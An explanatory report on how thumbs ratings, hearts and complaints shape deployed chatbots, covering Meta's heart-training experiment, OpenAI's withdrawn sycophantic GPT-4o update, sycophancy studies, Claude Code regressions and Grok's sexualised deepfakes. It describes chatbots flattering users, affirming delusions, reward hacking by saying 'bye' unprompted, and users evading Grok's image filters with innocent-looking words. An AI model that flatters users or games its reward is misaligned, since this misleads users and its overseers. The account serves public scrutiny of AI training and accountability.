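Companies regularly retrain their chatbots without a court order, partly on users' ratings. Training on ratings pushes a model towards answers that people like when they rate them. In a 2025 experiment at Meta, this made its chatbot more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye. At OpenAI, it probably helped make a new version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Ratings are a poor guide to rare or delayed harm, because few people rate answers and many who are misled by an answer are pleased with it.

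### From a click to a changed answer

A company first trains a model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. It usually uses ratings in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to practice prompts, a system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

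Users never see most of these practice answers, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would have rated them. Each rated conversation becomes a training example with a label, such as 1 for thumbs up and 0 for thumbs down. Given a conversation, the reward model estimates the chance of a thumbs up.

Suppose the reward model predicts a 90% chance that a user will give an answer a thumbs up. A common formula sets the penalty to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual rating. The penalty is about 0.1 if the user clicks thumbs up and about 2.3 if the user clicks thumbs down, so training adjusts the model much more after a thumbs down. After many such examples, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

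A thumbs-down therefore slightly lowers the reward model's score for answers similar to the one the user rated, but it doesn't correct that answer. A single click also doesn't show which similarities matter. If the man with bromism had clicked thumbs down on the advice he got, the reward model might have linked his click to the dangerous chemical, the length of the answer or the whole subject of salt. Thousands of similar clicks would help to separate these possibilities, but a rare fault produces too few.

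User ratings are only one factor in training. OpenAI says it also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. The result depends on how much weight each factor gets.

Companies can use ratings without training on them. In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions of a chatbot and compares their ratings. The results help the company decide which version to release, but they don't change either model. Staff can also read the conversations that got a thumbs-down to look for faults. Ratings can be less reliable for this purpose than for training a reward model, which learns from unfair thumbs-downs that a reviewer could ignore.

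### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, is the most detailed public account of training on real users' clicks. The training used the heart that people can add to a Meta AI response by holding a finger on it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a new user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down. People who already enjoy a chatbot may both click hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that a heart marks a better answer.

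Meta collected a million examples to train the reward model, and 100,000 of them had hearts. A random million would have had about 1,000. Every response without a heart counted as a 0, whether the user had found it dangerous, thought it was fine or never noticed the button. The reward model didn't use thumbs-downs, so the experiment shows the effect of training on praise rather than complaints.

Meta then trained three versions of a large Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions.

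| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Wrongful refusals in tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Meta trained the three objectives as separate tasks, each with its own prompts, rather than adding up three scores for every answer, as the weights might suggest. One reward model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, another scored answers to prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, and the heart model scored answers to prompts from real use. A charming answer could therefore be rewarded in the heart task even if the helpfulness model would have given it a low score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding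 a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high.

For the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,280. The researchers calculated that the true increase lies between about 19% and 37% for the aggressive version and between about 1% and 19% for the moderate version. These ranges are probably too narrow because the formula treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send dozens of hearts.

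The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The scale is arbitrary, so a 16% lower score doesn't mean the answers were 16% less useful. The share of unsafe answers in the safety tests rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, and tripling the weight on hearts didn't raise it further.

#### Refusals and goodbyes

People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down, so the heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this made little difference, and they relied on the separate safety task to correct the bias. Thumbs-downs could cause the same problem, because people angry at a correct refusal can click them.

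Users often gave a heart to close a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the aggressive version began to say goodbye unprompted. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a fantastic day and repeatedly said "bye". Both versions trained on hearts also ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

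The researchers saw this repetition only in the aggressive version. They described the moderate version as free of visible "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. But the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. The reward model had learned this from answers that users clicked on because they liked them, and which happened to share that feature, though no user had asked for it.

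The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers thought it would probably be useful only for tone and style. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. A company that trained on hearts could make its chatbot kinder without making it less likely to make false accusations, such as calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer.

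Meta could also use the heart model to predict, before a release, whether users would give a new version of the chatbot more hearts or fewer. This didn't require training the chatbot on hearts. The researchers had the model score ten earlier versions on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the results of live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Meta could therefore hold back a version that was predicted to get fewer hearts.

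Han and colleagues recognise that relying on this test alone would be risky, and they recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A version that had stopped agreeing with users' delusions might well receive fewer hearts, and a company that looked only at hearts would then not release it.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with a product that it said 500 million people were using each week. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that Jane Doe later blamed in her lawsuit. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

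The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

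OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train ChatGPT before the GPT‑4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, described them as part of how it normally teaches its models. The update gave the ratings an extra role, and adding a training signal can reduce the influence of the others.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it.

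OpenAI then had encouraging numbers, but a few testers were uneasy. They were the only people in the process who had noticed something that user ratings couldn't show. The company went with the numbers, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up from users and also used thumbs ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to please raters should do well when raters judge it, whether or not it has become more useful.

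OpenAI had completed the release by Friday 25 April. It monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good
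- add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some new versions before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

In its first statement, it had also promised to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or offer to tell users how much their ratings count. Knowing that would help users decide whether a thumbs-down is worth the trouble.

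OpenAI's explanation is plausible but hard to test from outside. The company called it an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How much of the flattery comes from users?

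Later research suggests that user ratings are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of their training. Each model took three tests of sycophancy, making nine comparisons. Training on people's preferences between answers raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or made no difference in the other five.

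Most of OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users was present before preference training. On a test of whether a model repeats the political or philosophical opinions of the person asking, it sided with the user 72% of the time after its initial training on text, 80% after training on example answers and 82% after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the people who choose the training data may be more responsible for this tendency than users' tastes are. Their experiment didn't include a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a live chatbot, so it can't show how much that signal contributed to ChatGPT's problem in April 2025.

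In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three sets of human preference data by how much each went along with the user. One set came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two answers to their own questions. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap of 8.6 percentage points is fairly small, and agreeing was often correct because the user was right.

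But the gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an unjustified claim about morals or a relationship. In another set, where more care was taken to include annotators from different countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Arena voters are more like people who give a chatbot's answers a thumbs up or down, because they are judging answers to questions they chose to ask. The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any subgroup with more than 100 examples. Still, it covers the kind of conversation in which flattery can do damage, such as one where a man wants to hear that his former girlfriend is the problem.

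Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. When the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause this, but a company that wants a warm chatbot could easily choose the same ones.

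### What Claude users rated highly

The clearest evidence that people like answers that may harm them comes from Anthropic's own user ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) first used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own values or lead the user to act against those values.

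According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 with Claude had severe "disempowerment potential" involving the user's beliefs. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's family and the intelligence services are plotting against him. Severe cases involving values made up about one conversation in 2,100, and those involving actions about one in 6,000.

The ratings came from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion.

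Ratings changed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude wrote, but they did not always fall. Conversations scored well below average when users seemed to have followed Claude's moral judgments or advice about what to do. Some users, for example, had sent a former partner a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Conversations still scored above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

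This is what one would expect if people rate conversations based on what they know at the time. Someone whose message to an ex-partner has gone badly can return to the chat and click thumbs down, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks Claude has helped to uncover it. If OpenAI had asked Allan Brooks for ratings in the second week of his delusion, he would probably have given good ones.

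The comparison has several weaknesses. People choose whether to rate, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so a user may have disliked the risky part but liked the rest. The data also cannot show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

Timing could also explain part of the result. The share of thumbs up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. The 14-month average is therefore a slightly low baseline for risky conversations, which cluster towards the end. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics, so it is less likely to come from a few subjects where people rate generously.

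High ratings need not lead to a harmful model if the company handles them well. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and used the reward model to pick the best ones. The reward model neither reproduced the raters' apparent preference for disempowering answers nor corrected for it, since the answers it picked were about as disempowering as answers picked at random.

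Some of the answers that counted as disempowering in that test look harmless. In one prompt, a tired and hungry user with a report due asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. One answer told the user to eat, take a short break and get back to work. The reward model scored it higher than an answer that gave much the same advice but then left the decision to the user. Many people would also prefer the first answer. Users would give many thumbs-downs to a chatbot trained never to give a direct answer, and some of those ratings would be justified.

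### Feedback in the conversation itself

Users also give feedback in their messages, by writing "great job", rephrasing a question or pointing out a mistake. A company could learn much more from these messages than from a thumbs up or down, because users often include their reasons.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the feedback users gave chatbots in two large public collections of chats. Praise was rare, and complaints were common later in a conversation. In one of the collections, many users who praised an answer had been trying to get the chatbot to break its rules, and thanked it when it did.

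Training on this feedback gave mixed results. When the researchers simply encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about, one model improved on most tests. Another improved slightly at best and got worse on the harder benchmark.

The researchers also had a stronger model use each complaint to rewrite the criticised answer, and then trained on the rewritten answers. This mostly helped on short questions that people had written for a test. On longer requests from real users, it did worse in all four comparisons than training on answers the stronger model had written without seeing the complaint.

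Some of the noise came from the method. The researchers used another AI model to find the feedback, and in a check on fully labelled conversations it correctly sorted only 55% of messages into praise, complaint or neither. A better classifier might get more useful feedback from the same chats. The feedback was also typed, so the results don't show how well thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would work, though those ratings are just as ambiguous and come with less explanation.

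### How rare harm disappears among the thumbs

Negative ratings may contain little information about serious harm, as an example with assumed numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and users rate 1% of each kind. Overall, 20% of ratings are negative, close to the share in Anthropic's data, but the share is only 15% for harmful conversations because people tend to like them. On average, of the 2,000 negative ratings, only one or two would be for harmful conversations.

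| | Harmful | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rated | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Thumbs up | 8.5 | 7,991.5 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs down | 1.5 | 1,998.5 | 2,000 |

On average, 1.5 of the 2,000 thumbs-downs are on harmful conversations. A reviewer could expect to find two in a random sample of 2,000 conversations, which is more than in the thumbs-downs. An average of 8.5 harmful conversations would enter the training data as examples of what users like.

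The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people were five times as likely to rate a harmful conversation and half of those ratings were negative, about 25 thumbs-downs would concern harm. Reviewers would then find harm much more easily by reading thumbs-downs than by reading conversations at random, but they would still have to read about 80 thumbs-downs for each harmful conversation. This second set of assumptions may be more accurate for harms that users notice and resent, such as an insult or a lost file.

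Comparing versions has the same weakness. If an update doubled the number of harmful conversations to 2,000 in a million and changed nothing else, the expected number of thumbs-downs would fall by about 0.5 under the original assumptions. Chance commonly moves a total of 2,000 thumbs-downs up or down by about 40. An A/B test that counted thumbs would therefore miss the change, or very slightly favour the worse version.

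### What ratings can detect

Ratings work well for common faults that users can see. If an update makes ChatGPT ignore half of each question or write broken code, people will notice at once and thumbs-downs will rise. With enough traffic, a company can also measure small changes in what people enjoy, as Meta did with an effect of fewer than 300 hearts per million prompts.

User ratings are a much weaker training signal when the user can't judge the answer. People often ask for medical or legal advice because they don't know the answer themselves, and a confident mistake can look just like a good answer. If the man with bromism had rated ChatGPT's advice on the day he asked for it, he could have judged only how it sounded.

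Companies could deal with part of this by having the chatbot ask a random sample of users, after a week or a month, whether its advice had turned out well. Choosing people at random would reduce the bias towards people who like to click rating buttons, and the delay would catch some of the regret that Anthropic found after people had acted. The follow-up question wouldn't identify people who still believed something false, so the company would also need reviewers to check a random sample of conversations against the facts.

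Even a perfect survey of users would leave out people like Jane Doe. Only her former boyfriend could rate the reports about her, and if he did, he probably clicked thumbs up.

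## When have complaints changed a deployed chatbot?

The clearest case is from August 2025, when OpenAI restored an old model to ChatGPT within days because paying customers wanted it back. In most other documented cases, complaints either helped a company find a fault it would have wanted to fix anyway, or came alongside lawsuits, press reports and pressure from regulators. It is hard to find a case in which one ordinary person's report changed a model, though this could happen without outsiders hearing about it.

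The delays in the table are measured from different starting points because companies rarely disclose when the first complaint arrived. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool and uses its Claude models.

| Case | Main route | Delay | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o returns to ChatGPT, August 2025 | Mass public complaint | 1 to 5 days from its removal | Old model restored for paying users | Six months |
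| Claude gives worse answers, August 2025 | Users' reports | 30 days for the first bug | Bugs fixed | Apparently |
| Claude Code reasons less by default, March 2026 | Users' feedback and public complaints | 34 days from the change | Default setting reversed | Apparently |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Users' feedback and public complaints | 15 days from the start of the bug | Bug fixed | Apparently |
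| Claude Code writes too little, April 2026 | Tests that followed complaints | 4 days from the change | System prompt reversed | Apparently |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Lawsuits, press and regulators | 13 months from Megan Garcia's lawsuit | Product rule, with age checks | Apparently, though teenagers may get round it |
| Grok limits edits to photos of real people, January 2026 | Press, public outcry and regulators | 17 days after X and xAI knew | Blocks, and limits on who can make images | Only partly effective |
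| X closes a gap in its age checks for pornography, 2026 | Regulator | "Immediate" after the regulator raised it | Product rule | Apparently |
| Meta AI stops answering questions about Robby Starbuck | Complaint to the company | Unclear | Answers about him blocked | No, the accusation came back in the voice feature |

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o felt human and had helped with anxiety and depression.

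Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Platformer dates the announcement by chief executive Sam Altman to the Sunday, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates it to the following Tuesday. The two outlets may be describing successive steps, since Altman posted about the model several times. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them.

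Complaints almost certainly caused this change. OpenAI had just decided to remove the model, and it reversed the very decision people were complaining about. Altman also conceded that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI may mainly have feared losing subscribers, but that would explain why the complaints worked rather than point to a different cause.

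OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers only, and kept it for six months. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice although Altman had promised plenty. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, along with new controls for tone and enthusiasm.

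This is the only case in the table where complaints may have influenced how a company trained later models. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the extra warmth came from training and how much from the new controls. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, for example, that would be half a million people. If the 0.1% was a share of all users, including people on the free plan who couldn't choose the model, the share among those who could was higher. TechRadar reported renewed anger, but this time OpenAI kept to its decision.

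Other people had reasons to want GPT-4o gone. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to the model in April 2025, and Jane Doe blames the model in her lawsuit. But nobody in Doe's position was taking part in the argument over whether to keep it. If OpenAI had ignored the protests, GPT-4o would have left ChatGPT three weeks before the company restored the account of Doe's former boyfriend, though we don't know whether that would have changed what he did.

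### Why Anthropic took weeks to find its faults

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected several models from 26 August to 5 September. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced that it had fixed these two bugs and was still looking for others. It thanked users for the "detailed community reports" that had helped it identify and isolate the two it had fixed.

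The next spring, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave a much fuller account of a second episode. In February 2026 the company had set Claude Code to reason at high effort by default. Some users complained that the tool thought for so long that it seemed to freeze. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made medium the default on 4 March.

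Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, so it restored the higher default on 7 April.

A bug appeared during that dispute. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can refer back to why it made an edit. On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and people reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

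The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week, and Anthropic released the fix on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, staff ran broader tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

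Complaints played a different part in each of these fixes. Anthropic reversed the effort setting because users objected to a trade-off it had made deliberately. In the case of the memory bug, complaints alerted the company to a clear mistake. They contributed only indirectly to the last fix, by prompting the investigation that uncovered the problem.

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but says they were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to a single fault. A bug can also be easy to miss in the overall complaint rate. Suppose that 1% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and that a bug affects one session in 20 and triples the rate there. The overall rate rises only to 1.1%, which a busy week or a wave of beginners could also cause.

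A few precise reports can be more useful than thousands of angry ones. If one user points out that the trouble starts after a long break, staff can compare sessions and find a problem rate of 3% with a break and 1% without. Anthropic says that people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

Users said Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and he called it "crummy" that an explanation took a month. Some customers suspect that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power, though the company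 says it never deliberately makes its models worse.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening, not several weeks later. Its charge that Anthropic made the tool worse "silently" is fair for the memory bug, but not for the new effort setting, which a message in the product had explained. If programmers had known that Claude was losing its reasoning, they could have started a new session or at least checked its work more carefully.

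On 23 April Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. This was modest compensation, but nobody had to file a claim to get it. People who had already cancelled got nothing, and someone who had lost an afternoon got the same as someone whose company had released faulty code.

### Grok's limits on undressing people

X and xAI told Canada's privacy regulator that in late December 2025 a new "Edit Image" button on X made it easy to alter other people's photos with Grok, and that users began using innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" to get sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The companies said they learned of this on 28 December (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026).

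Grok's account on X posted an apology for one such image that day. The account posts chatbot-generated text, so the apology may not have come from anyone at the company.

In early January the company limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. In a statement quoted by DW, it also said it would stop users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

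The group AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from the week after Christmas, but in about 10% of those from 13 and 14 January. Most of the drop therefore came before X's announcement or on the same day. The limit to paying subscribers may have caused much of the drop, unless X had switched on the new block before announcing it.

The new restrictions, as X worded them, covered the Grok account and the version of Grok built into X. They did not mention the separate Grok app and website, even though the "Edit Image" button sent users there. This may explain why later tests seem to disagree. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that an overwhelming majority of the Grok material in a mid-January analysis still showed nudity or sexual activity. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported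 that nine reporters found in early February that Grok would still sexualise people even when told those people didn't consent. But Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Users could have made some of them before January, so they don't prove that the block had failed, but guides to getting round it were circulating publicly. Also in June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked.

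Individual reports probably had little influence on the January limits. By 6 March, reports from Canadian users had led X to remove 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Each removal may have mattered a great deal to the person shown, but Grok was producing such pictures far faster than people could report them. xAI couldn't provide a similar breakdown for the separate app because it had no reliable way to count.

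Users targeted Jess Asato, a British MP, after she criticised Grok and its owner, Elon Musk. In July she asked the High Court in London for damages and for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. The American states of Virginia and Oregon sued in November over Grok's safeguards, and both cases are unresolved, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

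The EU's investigation was also undecided in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. A proper assessment might have led X to test the editing button before anyone had reason to complain.

### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited these chats to two hours a day, with further cuts to follow, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

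When Character.AI announced that it would ban children from talking to its chatbots, it cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention the lawsuits against it, Futurism noted. Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the ban to both lawmakers and lawsuits. The omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits had no effect, because a defendant has reason not to suggest that the people suing it were right.

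Character.AI had also introduced limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia filed her lawsuit in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company can hardly have developed those limits in a day. It may have known a lawsuit was coming, or already been working on the limits and chosen that day to announce them.

eSafety, the Australian regulator, describes the ban as in force. How well it works depends on the age checks. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users can easily enter a false date of birth, but its guide appears to predate the ban and so may not cover the new checks. A 15-year-old who gets past them may also be worse off than before, if the service then treats them as an adult.

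### Separating complaints from other pressure

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 because of the Grok images. While examining the evidence, it found that some accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography in certain circumstances. It told X, which "implemented immediate changes", according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The cause of these changes is unusually clear, because there had been no public campaign about the gap and the changes matched what Ofcom had raised. However, they concerned access to posts, not what Grok generates.

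The timing of Grok's own limits is much less helpful in identifying their cause. They came 17 days after the companies knew of the problem and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) links them to worried regulators, while Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) mentions widespread criticism. Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened his investigation the day after X announced the limits, so it could have influenced only later measures, such as sweeps to find and remove deepfakes.

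X promised to stop users from generating Grok images of real women in bikinis, but only in countries where such images are illegal. The images harm women in much the same way wherever they live, so legal risk probably explains this restriction better than the number of complaints does. The ban on editing real people's photos applied to users everywhere, so public outrage may have mattered more in that decision.

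Dated internal records would settle many of these questions. They could show when the first report reached someone able to act on it, whether engineers were already working on a fix, and the reasons managers gave for approving it. If Character.AI had planned its ban before any family sued, the lawsuits may only have hastened it. Lawsuits can make such records public, but the records may stay private when a case settles early, as Garcia's did.

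Another test would compare similar faults within one company. If two faults drew about the same number of complaints and did about the same damage, but the company quickly fixed only the one newspapers had reported, press coverage would be the more likely cause of the fix. Outsiders can't make this comparison because companies don't publish complaints by fault. Companies' own explanations for their fixes are also biased, because thanking users for feedback is free and makes customers feel valued, while crediting a lawsuit or a regulator could be expensive.

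### The case for fixing faults without replying

Companies can reasonably argue that they can learn from complaints without answering every one. Anthropic needed a few good reports to find the memory bug, and the fix helped everyone, including people who had never noticed the problem. If its engineers had spent those weeks writing personal replies, users might have waited longer for the fix.

A change that satisfies one person can make the product worse for someone else. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort partly because of complaints about delays, and then received complaints about quality. Character.AI's ban applies even to teenagers who used its characters without being harmed, and blocking one person's name affects everyone who shares it. A company that changed its model after every plausible complaint could spend most of its time reversing earlier changes.

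Settings can resolve some of these conflicts. Claude Code users can choose how long the tool should think, and ChatGPT users can choose a friendlier tone. But most Claude Code users kept the default, so a setting helps mainly those who know about it. Settings don't help Asato, because a stranger is deciding what Grok should do with her photo.

The companies' argument about changing the model is good, but a company can tell people what it decided without changing anything for them. Once Anthropic had found the memory bug, it could have sent one standard message to everyone who had reported forgetfulness, which would have taken far less work than investigating each report separately.

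### What companies could publish

No chatbot company appears to publish how many reports led to a change in a model, or to regularly tell complainants about such changes. OpenAI comes close in its release notes, where it says GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, but it doesn't say how many people complained or how much the answers improved. Anthropic's account of Claude Code gives the causes and dates in detail, but not the number of reports.

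A useful disclosure would group reports by fault. For each fault, it would give:

- the number of reports, with those from non-users counted separately
- how many of them staff could reproduce
- the date of the first report and the date of the fix
- what the company changed, such as a filter, the system prompt or the model's weights
- how often the fault appeared in the same test before and after the change
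- how many complainants the company told, and how many new reports arrived afterwards

An invented entry might read: "We received 412 reports of the chatbot falsely claiming that private people had committed crimes. Sixty came from non-users, and we reproduced 57 of the 412. The first report came on 3 March, and we released a new model on 20 May. The rate of these claims in tests fell from 1.2% to 0.3%. We notified 390 people and have received six new reports since." If Arve Hjalmar Holmen had a reference number linking his complaint to that entry, he could see that the company had acted and that the problem hadn't disappeared completely.

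If a fault lets people get past the safeguards, companies would have to fix it before publishing the details, because describing it earlier would help people exploit it. Companies may also worry that publishing the figures would make them look worse than competitors who publish nothing.

Since the Canadian investigation began, X and xAI have agreed to send the Privacy Commissioner regular reports that "explain and demonstrate the effectiveness of their safeguards", according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. If those reports included the results of repeated tests, the Commissioner could check whether the January limits had lasted, rather than wait for more victims to complain.

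## Would an ombudsman or another outside body do better?

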